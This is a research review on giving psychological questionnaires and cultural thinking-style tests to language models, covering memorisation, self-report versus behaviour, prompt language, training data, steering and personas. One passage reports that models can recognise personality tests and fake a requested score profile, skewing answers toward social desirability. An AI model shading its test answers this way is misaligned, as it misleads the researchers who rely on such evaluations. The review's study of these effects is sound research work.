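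In another test, researchers gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, and asked them to write out the item. They scored how close each answer was in meaning to the real item. The average was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 for a short definition of the trait. A typical model therefore seemed to have learned the questionnaire's topic more than its items. GPT-5 scored 0.56, which is harder to explain without some memory of the items.

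The models were also very good at naming the trait behind an item and at producing a score on request. GPT-5 missed its target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. But neither task requires remembering the test, because anyone who understands "reserved" can tell that the item is about extraversion and choose the answer that lowers the score. The results show that models could fake a profile if asked to, but they don't show that models do this in ordinary testing.

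The AHS, its scoring key and many triads are in print, so they may be in a model's training data. It is hard to predict how that would affect a score. A model trained on articles about the train, bus and tracks triad might give the answer those articles attribute to East Asians or the one they attribute to Americans.

New items can help show whether a model is relying on memory. If it scores the same on new items as on old ones of equal difficulty and content, memory isn't needed to explain its score. People also have to answer both sets, or we can't tell what a high score on the new items means. Sun and Wang wrote new items to test for the effect of Chinese prompts, but they also changed the models and much of the content, so their failure to find the effect doesn't show that the original models had relied on memory.

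New items don't solve the other problems. Tosato and colleagues rewrote personality items to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the models' answers varied about as much as they had on the originals. Later models may also train on the new items once researchers publish them.

### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

If a questionnaire measures a real disposition, its scores should help predict how a model behaves in other tasks. Researchers have tested this mainly for personality, not cognitive style, so the results apply to the AHS only by analogy.

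*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models two questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-control. The models then did tasks that psychologists use to study behaviour. In a card game, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, risking a penalty with each one. Another task tested whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

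About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to a user.

The design makes a link hard to find because much of the analysis compares runs of the same model, which differed only in temperature, a standard opening instruction and chance. If a model's agreeableness hardly varies from run to run, it can't predict much, even if agreeable models do behave differently from disagreeable ones. Comparing different models is a better way to test whether they do.

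Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, made such a comparison, using 300 new items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. It also wrote 100 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies from all the models. The study measured repeat stability and cross-test stability as well as behaviour:

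| Comparison | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire scores on repeated runs | At least 0.965 |
| Direct statements and scenario questions about the same tendencies | −0.07 |
| Questionnaire scores and human ratings of the replies | 0.09 |
| Human ratings and other models' ratings of the replies | 0.51 |

The near-zero correlation between statements and scenarios may be partly due to noise, as there were only five scenario questions for each tendency. The low correlation with behaviour is harder to attribute to noise, because the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored as much less guarded than the average model on the self-report questionnaire, but people rated it slightly more guarded.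 Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the questionnaire still barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

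That contrast is weaker than it sounds because, for this comparison, the researchers kept only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed. People therefore chose the impulsive action between 30 and 70 percent of the time, so a model that chose it 55 percent of the time wasn't necessarily more impulsive than they were. Stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked against one another in the dilemmas.

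Questions about a specific behaviour can predict it better than questions about broad traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They asked 11 models about particular behaviour, with statements such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the risk, honesty and sycophancy tasks, close to the figure of about 0.47 for people's stated intentions. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions.

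Part of that success came from the model's earlier answers being in the same conversation. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to users, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. When results from all the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation.

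Many AHS statements are at least as broad as a Big Five item. "The whole is greater than the sum of its parts" doesn't mention any particular judgement, so there is little reason to expect agreement with it to predict how a model will explain a colleague's lateness. Researchers who test that link should give the scale and the explanation task in separate conversations. Otherwise, a model that has just agreed with 18 holistic statements may give a holistic explanation because of those earlier answers.

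### Advice about depression

Prompt language can also affect judgements that resemble everyday use more than a questionnaire does. The advertising slogans were one case, and the depression study is another. It tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, using a scenario in which a friend writes about having trouble concentrating and no energy. The model had to answer as a person from China or the United States would, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to recommend a therapist. Each combination of model, language and country had 100 runs.

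| Model | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 72.3 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 46.1 | 23.9 |

Both models recommended a therapist more often in English. For DeepSeek, the language gap was 31 points when the imaginary friends lived in China and 17 points when they lived in the United States. Setting the scene in the United States lowered GPT-4o's rating of how depressed the friend was, but slightly raised DeepSeek's rating in English.

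The study reports an effect size of d = 76.9 for the language difference in DeepSeek's ratings of depression, but its averages and standard deviation give about 9.2. Even that figure is so large mainly because DeepSeek's answers hardly varied from run to run.

The results depend on one short message, so a small translation problem could matter. Two bilingual speakers checked the Chinese version, but its word for energy, *liqi*, usually means physical strength. The friend may therefore sound more tired and less depressed in Chinese. That could lower the ratings even if attitudes to therapy didn't differ between cultures, but it wouldn't explain why the gap was so much larger for DeepSeek than for GPT-4o.

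A preference for therapy isn't a thinking style, so the study can't show that either model is more holistic in Chinese. The models also gave only ratings, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek's scores of 46 and 70 would lead to different advice or to the same gentle suggestion to talk to someone. Because self-ratings have been poor predictors of what models write, researchers would need to collect free replies to several such messages and count how often each model recommends a therapist.

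## What in a model could produce a cultural tendency?

DeepSeek-V3 recommended a therapist less often in Chinese than in English, and a difference like this could have several causes. The model may have learned different habits from Chinese and English text, or the translated question may not mean quite the same thing. The prompt may also suggest who is supposed to be answering. The way models store concepts and their training as assistants could also affect answers in every language. Each of these influences should produce a different pattern of answers on the tests of thinking style.

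### Training text in each language

A language model learns to continue text as its writers did. Most Chinese text comes from people who grew up speaking Chinese, so a model that continues a Chinese prompt will tend to produce what those people would write. As a simplification, suppose that the model blends the answers of different kinds of writer:

P(answer) = Σ P(writer | prompt) × P(answer | writer)

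Here P(writer | prompt) is the weight of each kind of writer after a given prompt, and P(answer | writer) is how often that kind of writer gives that answer. Suppose Chinese writers choose relational pairs 75 percent of the time and American writers 60 percent, as the students in Talhelm's earlier work did. If Chinese writers have a weight of 5 percent after an English prompt and 95 percent after a Chinese one, the model will choose relational pairs 61 percent of the time in English and 74 percent in Chinese.

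On this account, most models should become somewhat more holistic in Chinese on most tests. The account doesn't directly explain why about 85 percent of the pairings made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were relational, since a blend of 60 and 75 percent can't reach 85. But a model that nearly always gives the most popular answer to each triad could make relational pairings more often than the people it learned from.

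The clearest evidence that text in one language shapes answers in that language comes from research on politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 190 million Chinese documents from an open training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6 percent of the documents shared long stretches of wording with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

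The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, on extra Chinese documents before giving it standard training in English as an assistant. When the extra documents were 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were almost 80 percent of the time more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the model without extra documents. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but smaller effect. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) with simplified Chinese.

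Commercial models show the pattern this experiment predicts. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it only about half the time, so Chinese prompts didn't make answers more favourable in general.

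Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country. Chinese political news fits that description fairly well. Thinking style fits it less well, because no ministry dictates how newspapers group everyday objects such as trains, buses and tracks, and English text also links trains with tracks. Any effect of Chinese text on the triads should therefore be weaker than its effect on political answers, and could easily be too weak to notice.

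### Translation

A translated item can change the score even if the model has no tendency that depends on language. The shift on each item then has two parts:

shift = effect of the language + effect of this translation

An effect of the language should appear across many items, while translation effects vary from item to item. Suppose a model's answers to four questions about change shift by 0, 0, 0 and 2 points between English and Chinese. The average shift is 0.5 points, the same as if every answer had shifted by half a point, but the single large shift suggests a problem with that question.

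A flawed translation should also shift different models in the same direction. It is therefore a less natural explanation for why GPT-4o and ERNIE shifted in opposite directions on the triads, unless they interpreted an ambiguous word differently.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) found that prompt language changed models' answers even after first-language speakers had corrected the translations. They gave ten models 63 survey questions about values in 11 languages. Corrected translations can still differ in tone, though, and these questions don't measure thinking style.

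Translators may also add a cultural cue without meaning to. In the story about lateness given to GPT-4o and ERNIE, the colleague was called "Z" in English but "Xiao Li" in Chinese. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found that one local word at the start of a prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, could make a model's answers much more local. A Chinese name might do the same, and a researcher would then mistake the effect of the name for an effect of the language.

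To check for this, researchers could translate the Chinese items back into English as literally as possible, keeping names like Xiao Li, and give the model both these and the original English items. If the back-translated items also produce more holistic answers, the items' content is responsible, not the Chinese language. Using several independent translators would show how much the result depends on any one of them.

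### Concepts shared across languages

A model processes text in layers, each producing a vector for every token. If a model had entirely separate vectors in Chinese and English for trains, tracks and everything else, it could easily have a different thinking style in each language. But models seem to share a good deal between languages. Veselovsky and colleagues summarise work by Wendler and others (2024), which found that a model's underlying concepts lean towards English, and by Lindsey and others (2025), which found that models often use the same internal pathways for a task in different languages. Other researchers think the shared form is neutral rather than English. But some neurons, the small units inside a model, help it write in one particular language.

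*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* treats this sharing as evidence against the idea that each language activates a different "cultural mind". That conclusion is too strong, because shared concepts can still lead to different answers. Suppose the probability of a relational pairing is

P(relational) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + b))

where c comes from the shared concepts and b from the prompt language. With c = 0.4 and b = 0, the model makes about 60 percent relational pairings. If Chinese adds b = 0.7, the figure rises to 75 percent, although the concepts haven't changed. If b is 0 in both languages, the answers are the same. Sharing makes similar answers easier to explain, but it doesn't guarantee them. The political answers in the study of state media differed considerably between languages, and those models presumably share concepts too.

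Veselovsky and colleagues looked for the place where culture enters the calculation. They used questions such as which of two names is common "here", George or Sergey. Their method, activation patching, works roughly like this:

1. Give the model the question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B, and save the vector for the last token after one layer.
2. Give it the question in English, with the options labelled 1 and 2.
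3. Replace the English prompt's vector at the same layer with the saved one, and let the model finish.

When they replaced the vector in an early layer, the model still chose the American name. Replacing it in a late layer made the model answer with a letter, as if it were completing the Russian prompt. Replacing it in between, at around layers 23 to 30 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, made the model more likely to choose the Russian name by its number. The copied vector therefore contained some information about the culture but not the finished answer. Stating where the user lives had a stronger effect than changing the language, in the same layers.

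The team also changed the answers by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity. To make the vector, they averaged the activity for prompts that stated a country and subtracted the average for prompts that didn't. The table shows how often Gemma then gave the local answer.

| Questions | Local language only | Vector added | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
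| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Culture, written by an OpenAI model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| Culture, from an existing benchmark | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The vector helped a lot with cities but not much with the broader questions about culture. One of the two options was always American, so the vector might have represented only "not the American answer". The researchers saw a similar improvement when each option came from a different culture, which makes that less likely. Even so, which names are common in Russia is a matter of fact, and a vector that helps a model retrieve such facts may not affect how it explains someone's behaviour.

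The language itself seems to have a weaker effect. Vectors computed from the difference between English prompts and their translations worked less well than vectors for a stated country. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports a similar test, in which language vectors improved accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 percentage points and reduced it in some settings.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate neurons that respond to culture from those that respond to language. The researchers identified neurons that respond mainly to text in one language and neurons that respond mainly to text about one culture, keeping the most selective 1 percent of each. Neurons that appear only in the culture group may store culture independently of language. Researchers could switch off these neurons during a triad test, then switch off the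 language neurons instead, and compare the results to see which kind the answers depend on.

### Training the model as an assistant

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to answer requests. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference optimisation then raises the probability of replies that people or another model chose, relative to the ones they rejected.

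If people prefer balanced, friendly replies, preference training could make a model look holistic on questionnaires by teaching it to endorse compromise and harmony. The effect should appear in every language but be weaker on the triads, since pairing train with tracks is no more or less polite than pairing it with bus. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* attributes ERNIE's identical top ratings of calm feelings to preference training. Models also seem able to recognise personality tests. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 did so from as few as five questions with over 90 percent accuracy, according to *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024).

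The example replies may matter more than the preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages and measured whether their answers to 550 questions about values were supportive, opposed or neutral on each question's topic. Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the answers to match the training examples. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

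In each case, the model had moved in the direction its training examples leaned. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent of those from WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive. Developers choose such data to teach a model to follow instructions, but the model can also pick up a habit of neutrality or agreement from it. This could explain why some models agree too readily with questionnaire statements while others, like the ones Braun tested, lean towards "no".

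Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference optimisation changes values little, because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets differ mostly in style. In their own results, however, one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. When the researchers built pairs of replies with opposite values, another method, DPO, raised one model's support for immigration by 0.53. Preference training can therefore change what a model expresses if the data contain a clear contrast. It is unknown whether any developer's data contrast holistic with analytic replies.

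Assistant training can also matter more than extra training text from a culture. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) rated models' answers from 1 to 5 on how appropriate they were for Arabic culture. One of the models, Fanar-1, is a version of Gemma 2 9B with additional training on Arabic text. The researchers took versions of both models without assistant training and fine-tuned them on the same general-purpose instructions, which were translated into Arabic but had no specifically Arab content. Fanar-1 then scored 2.69 and Gemma about 2.63, so the extra Arabic text seems to have added only 0.06 points. With its own assistant training instead, Fanar-1 scored 0.66 points higher.

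That result is consistent with the experiment on Chinese state media, because appropriate behaviour and political opinions are different things to learn. It also suggests that a model's origin could affect its answers through the people who write and choose its example replies, even if two companies train on much the same web text.

Assistant training also does not push every model towards the same culturally neutral personality. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after this training on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Llama and Qwen moved towards allowing the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) gave four models, before and after training, choices between two identities, one of which was culturally linked to a given item. Training strengthened a weak existing association,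 raising the rate at which the models chose the linked identity from 51–55 percent, barely above chance, to 60–74 percent.

Deliberately training a model on one culture can make its answers too uniform. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that such training brought models' answers closer to the target group's, but the diversity of those answers fell below 11 on a scale where people scored 37.9. A model could therefore match a country's average on a thinking-style test while its answers varied far less than those of the country's people.

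### A nationality in the prompt

A prompt that assigns the model a nationality specifies whose answer to produce. A Chinese role gives Chinese writers more weight in the formula for blended writers, even if the prompt is in English. If their weight is already close to 100 percent, switching the prompt to Chinese can't raise it much further. The role alone should therefore reproduce most of the language effect, and also switching the language should change little.

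The existing results fit this prediction fairly well. In Lu's study, English prompts with a Chinese role produced answers much like those to Chinese prompts. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that asking for a country's perspective brought answers closer to that country's values than asking in its language did. Doing both was no better than asking for the perspective in English. With or without these cues, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. These surveys don't sort countries into East and West as the theory of thinking styles does, so Japan can appear in the same group as Western countries.

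Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country doesn't always produce an accurate imitation. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown asked eight models to answer a values survey as people from six countries. Seven moved closer to the requested countries' values overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from them fell by about 24 percent, but Llama 3.1 moved further away for five of the six countries. When asked to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American values than to French ones. No model came close to China's values.

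Newer models also respond strongly to such cues. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others on 101 questions about values. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer to the answers of people who live there.

Stereotypes could explain part of this. Veselovsky and colleagues found that stories became more alike and more stereotypical when the prompt stated a country. If a model's training text describes Chinese people as holistic thinkers, asking it to play a Chinese person might lead it to exaggerate the difference. Researchers could test this by comparing its answers with those of Chinese participants on tasks where the textbook prediction is wrong.

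### Experiments that separate the causes

Comparing a model before and after its assistant training is difficult because untuned models often don't follow instructions. When *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked untuned models to list properties of abstract concepts, more than half of their replies were unusable. Worked examples helped, but examples that emphasised one kind of property raised its share of the answers by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points in tuned models. On a triad test, a worked example that pairs a rabbit with a carrot could similarly make an untuned model look holistic.

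Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing probabilities instead of using examples. They give both versions of the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Of a train, a bus and tracks, the two that go together are the train and the", and record the probability each version assigns to "bus" and to "tracks". Reordering the objects and using several sentences would guard against results that depend on one particular order or wording.

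Steering offers a more direct test of the internal cause. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for values that could work for triads. The researchers pair each situation with two opposite responses, written without mentioning any country, and average the difference in internal activity:

v = average of (activity with response A − activity with response B)

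They then add a multiple of v to the model's activity while it answers. For thinking style, A could be the relational answer to a triad and B the categorical one. If Chinese prompts make a model more relational, the prompts should already shift its activity in the direction of v, and subtracting that shift should make its answers match the ones it gives in English. If the answers still differ, something else is causing the difference, perhaps the translation.

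No published study seems to have run either experiment on holistic and analytic thinking. The nearest results concern politics, values and cultural knowledge.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern on thinking-style tests | Experiment to isolate it | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Small shifts on many items and in most models, with some spread to related languages | Give copies of one model extra text in different languages | Waight and colleagues changed political answers this way |
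| Translation | Large shifts on a few items, usually in the same direction across models | Use several translators and back-translated English items | Bulté and Rigouts Terryn corrected translations but didn't compare versions |
| Shared concepts | Similar answers in each language, unless the language adds its own influence | Copy or add internal activity between prompts | Veselovsky and colleagues changed answers about names and cities |
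| Assistant training | Agreeable or neutral questionnaire answers in every language, with less effect on triads | Compare untuned and tuned versions | Bhatia and colleagues traced changes in values |
| Nationality in the prompt | Much the same answers from a Chinese role in English as from a Chinese prompt | Combine every nationality with every language | Lu and colleagues tried a Chinese role in English |

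## What can these results show about how a model thinks?

In 2023, GPT-4 made about 85 percent relational pairings on ten triads. Someone could use that result to support any of these claims:

- Answers: GPT-4 gave these answers to these triads under these conditions.
- Disposition: GPT-4 has a lasting tendency to pair objects by relation.
- Processing: GPT-4 thinks holistically, meaning that it works out its answers by attending to relations and context.

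The claim about answers needs only a careful record of the model version, prompt, settings and replies. It stays true even if the model had memorised the triads or the wording was odd, because it only describes how the model answered under those conditions.

If a model has a holistic or analytic disposition, that disposition should also show in answers that nobody has collected yet. Testing this requires new triads, paraphrased questions and tasks that don't look like tests, such as deciding which products a shop should display together. Even consistent answers may not reflect holism. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias towards high or low numbers is itself stable, especially within one questionnaire, so this bias could consistently raise a model's AHS score.

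Even a perfectly stable disposition doesn't establish how a model processes information. A program that looked up its answers in a long list of triads, with the relational pair marked in each, would always give the holistic answer. Language models do much more than that, since they can answer triads they have never seen, but consistent answers alone don't show how they do it. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, suggests comparing people and models on their errors, how well they generalise to new tasks, and their internal representations.

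### Is predicting the next word holistic?

ChatGPT predicts each word from the entire context instead of breaking the input into separate parts, and Jin and colleagues suggested that this might itself be a form of holistic thinking. If so, researchers could determine from how a language model works whether it is holistic, without testing it on triads.

The argument relies on two meanings of "context". A language model's context is all the text it has received so far, while cultural psychologists use the word for an object's surroundings, such as the plants and water around a fish. *Culture and Attention* uses the second meaning when it defines holistic cognition as "attending to objects in relation to their context". Suppose a prompt describes a red fish, some plants and a rock, then asks what colour the fish is. A model that processes the whole prompt and answers "red" has used all of its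 context, but its answer concerns only the fish, not its surroundings.

The same mechanism also produces analytic answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't choose the relational pair on 13 to 15 percent of the triads, and they had processed the whole prompt on those triads too. Language models also write formal proofs, a clear example of analytic reasoning, by predicting one word after another. They have to use the earlier text to do this, because each step of a proof depends on the premises and the steps before it. Models use the whole context for every answer, so this can't explain why some answers are relational and others categorical, or why GPT-4o made more relational pairings than ERNIE.

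Jin and colleagues also argued for the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that ChatGPT's answers follow rules learned from its training data and that following rules resembles analytic thinking. But "rule" has two senses in this argument. An analytic thinker applies explicit rules, such as "whatever is true of all birds is true of penguins". A network learns a large set of numbers, which produce both its relational and its categorical answers.

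The researchers offered both arguments only as possibilities and ran their tests to find out more. A better test of the idea would measure how much an object's surroundings affect a model's judgement of the object. For example, a model that accepts images could take Masuda and Nisbett's test of recognising fish against changed backgrounds. Unlike the argument from word prediction, this test could show that a model isn't holistic.

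### Looking inside a model

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) looked for psychological traits in models' internal activity. They had 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, including the Self-Construal Scale (SCS) but no test of holistic thinking. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student would. They tested 14 versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, half of them instruction-tuned.

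The larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations among the students' traits but exaggerated it. In the largest tuned Qwen model, the slope relating the model's correlations to the students' was 1.53. Where two of the students' correlations differed by 0.20, the model's would typically differ by about 0.31. Hsu and colleagues then looked for internal evidence in several ways:

- Decoding: they tested whether a simple formula could predict a student's trait scores from the model's activity. For the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, 78 of 96 predictions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.29.
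- Geometry: for each trait, they subtracted the model's average activity for low scorers from its activity for high scorers, which gives a direction. In the largest tuned Qwen, the similarities between these directions correlated at 0.66 with the correlations between the students' traits.
- Steering: they added directions to a model's activity and checked whether its answers changed in a pattern like the human one. In one run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the match was modest (0.28). A run with directions found by another method gave 0.14, which was not significant.

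Successful decoding shows that a model's activity contains the information, but the model may not use it to choose an answer. Steering comes closer to identifying a cause, but the steering experiments didn't test whether these directions produced the models' predictions about the students, and Hsu and colleagues don't claim that they did.

The untuned version of the largest Qwen also exaggerated the students' correlations, with a slope of 1.28, but its internal geometry hardly resembled the human pattern (0.13). Similar answers are therefore weak evidence of similar processing, since two models can behave alike and still differ considerably inside on this measure.

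Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of activity inside a model that control some of its character traits. A vector that made a model more holistic on many tasks would be good evidence of a disposition with an internal cause. But the vector might represent what a holistic person would answer rather than a holistic way of reaching answers.

### Who is answering?

Researchers who attribute a disposition also have to specify whose disposition it is. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is interacting with something like a character in a story the model is writing.

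If they are right, an ordinary AHS score describes the Assistant, and the same model could score differently as another character. Lu and colleagues found that models gave more holistic answers in English when told to be an average person living in China. Sun and Wang argue that if a simple instruction can change the answers, the tendency isn't intrinsic. But a British person asked to answer as an average Chinese person would probably change their answers too, and would still have a thinking style of their own. The finding shows that the model can play another character, but doesn't establish whether its usual character has a thinking style.

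The distinction between author and character also matters for processing. A novelist can write a detective who reasons by strict logic while coming up with the plot by free association. Similarly, the Assistant might give holistic answers even if nothing in the network's calculations resembles holistic thinking. Reasoning about AI psychology in human terms, as Marks and colleagues recommend, may help predict what the Assistant will do, but it doesn't show that the network processes information as a person does.

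Other researchers want to use a model to study a human population. They need varied answers, and repeated runs of one prompt don't vary much. The design in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) is better suited. It starts from a national panel of 2,058 people who had answered questionnaires on personality, values, cognitive style and other topics. The researchers gave a model one person's exact answers to one questionnaire and had it complete a different one in a new conversation. They did this for 40 people per pair of questionnaires and could compare each simulated person with a real one.

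Each possible subject calls for a different way of asking and a different comparison:

| Subject | How to question it | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | Use the chatbot as people normally do, with no added role | The chatbot's behaviour in everyday use |
| An imagined person | Describe the person in the prompt | Answers from people who fit the description |
| A human population | Supply information about many real individuals | Both the average and the spread of those people's answers |
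| The network | Assign many roles and examine the internal activity | The activity and answers in the other roles, to see what stays the same |

The existing studies don't all test the same subject. Yuan's and Atari's teams, for example, asked about an ordinary or average person instead of the chatbot itself. Results may therefore differ partly because the studies tested different characters. Meyer and colleagues tested each model in its default state, which they consider most relevant to how people use it, but they say that what counts as an individual model is still an open question.

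### Why human norms may not apply

Suppose a student makes 8 relational pairings on ten triads, and you know only that the student is equally likely to be Chinese or American. If Chinese students choose the relational pair 75 percent of the time and Americans 60 percent, the probability of getting exactly 8 is about 0.28 for a Chinese student and 0.12 for an American. The chance that this student is Chinese is then

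0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12) = 0.70

Real students differ within each country, so the score would be less informative but still a useful clue. The calculation works because the student must belong to one of two groups whose typical scores we know. GPT-4 belongs to neither group, so a score near the Chinese average doesn't mean that it answered for the same reason as a Chinese student.

We also can't infer much about the rest of GPT-4's thinking from the score. Na, Gonzalez and their co-authors found that these tests distinguish groups of people but not individuals, and a test of GPT-4 includes only one model. Comparing many independently developed models from each country would be closer to comparing cultures. Such a study could find a real difference between the groups even if no single model had a consistent style.

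Comparing a model with a human norm also assumes that the questions work the same way for both. This is a reasonable starting assumption when comparing people, who have similar brains and grow up among other people, although it did not hold for the AHS between Britain and Japan. It is less reasonable for a chatbot. Meyer and colleagues point out that many personality items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume that the respondent has a body or a will. The SCS has the same problem, because it is unclear who a chatbot's "authority figures" would be.

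Agreeing with the AHS statement that everything in the universe is related doesn't require a body or a social life. But before treating a model's agreement as a sign of holistic thinking, we would want to know that it correlates with the same other answers as it does in people. Models fail this check on personality questionnaires because of response bias.

Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Tests designed for models might find stable dispositions that human questionnaires miss. The paper describes one approach that replaces questionnaire statements with judgements about more than 100,000 words. This approach separates the judgements that models share from each model's general bias and its reactions to particular words. Those reactions would form a pattern of behaviour specific to that model.

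### Should psychologists test models at all?

Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT "exhibits" a more holistic cognitive style in Chinese, which sounds like a claim about how the model processes information. Zhang and Lu were more cautious when they spoke to Dolan, saying that they weren't suggesting AI "possesses" culture as humans do, and that the tendencies probably reflect cultural patterns in the training text. They think the tendencies matter because a chatbot's advice may influence people who don't realise that the language of their question affects the answer.

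That argument doesn't depend on how a model thinks, because a slogan can change an advertising campaign whatever process produced it. But it does require a lasting tendency, because one that disappears when users reword their questions won't push many decisions in the same direction. Sun and Wang's failure to find the effect in newer models is therefore a bigger problem for Lu and Zhang than the objection that models don't have minds.

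Sun and Wang make that objection too. They say that treating a model's answers as a real social orientation or cognitive style is anthropomorphism. They argue that a collectivism scale assumes the respondent has a concept of self, whereas a language model has no self and generates text from probabilities. Researchers who overlook this difference may mistake a model's mimicry of human answers for cognition.

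The point about the self is a good reason to distrust the SCS, the collectivism questionnaires and the overlapping circles. It applies less to the triads and syllogisms, which are about things like trains and cigarettes. The point about probabilities is weaker. Human thought depends on electrical signals between nerve cells, but that doesn't tell us whether a person is holistic or analytic. Likewise, to tell whether a model is holistic or analytic, we would need to know what kind of calculation produces its probabilities.

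There is also a good case for giving models psychological tests. Psychologists can't observe human thought directly either, so they infer it from behaviour, even in babies who can't yet speak. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who compares studying a model to meeting an alien and argues that researchers already have methods for "another kind of alien intelligence: human children". *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mechanisms behind models' apparent cognitive abilities remain poorly understood, so behavioural tests can at least suggest what to look for inside the models.

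*Reflection-Bench* (2024) also gives a practical reason to test models. We trust people with everyday tasks because of the abilities and habits they have shown, and tests might give us similar grounds for trusting AI agents. These reasons justify giving models the tests, but not interpreting a model's score in the same way as a person's.

### Machine culture

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu and colleagues propose that models have a "machine culture" of their own rather than an Eastern or Western one. In their account, a model's outputs combine statistical patterns from text and don't come from lived experience. Changing the prompt language rearranges those patterns without activating a stable cultural framework, and training on many languages blends contradictory tendencies. They stress that "machine culture" refers to regularities in a model's behaviour, not to psychological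 constructs such as beliefs or values.

This frees researchers from having to place every model somewhere between China and the United States. It also lets them describe behaviour with no obvious human equivalent, such as ERNIE's uniform top ratings for calm feelings.

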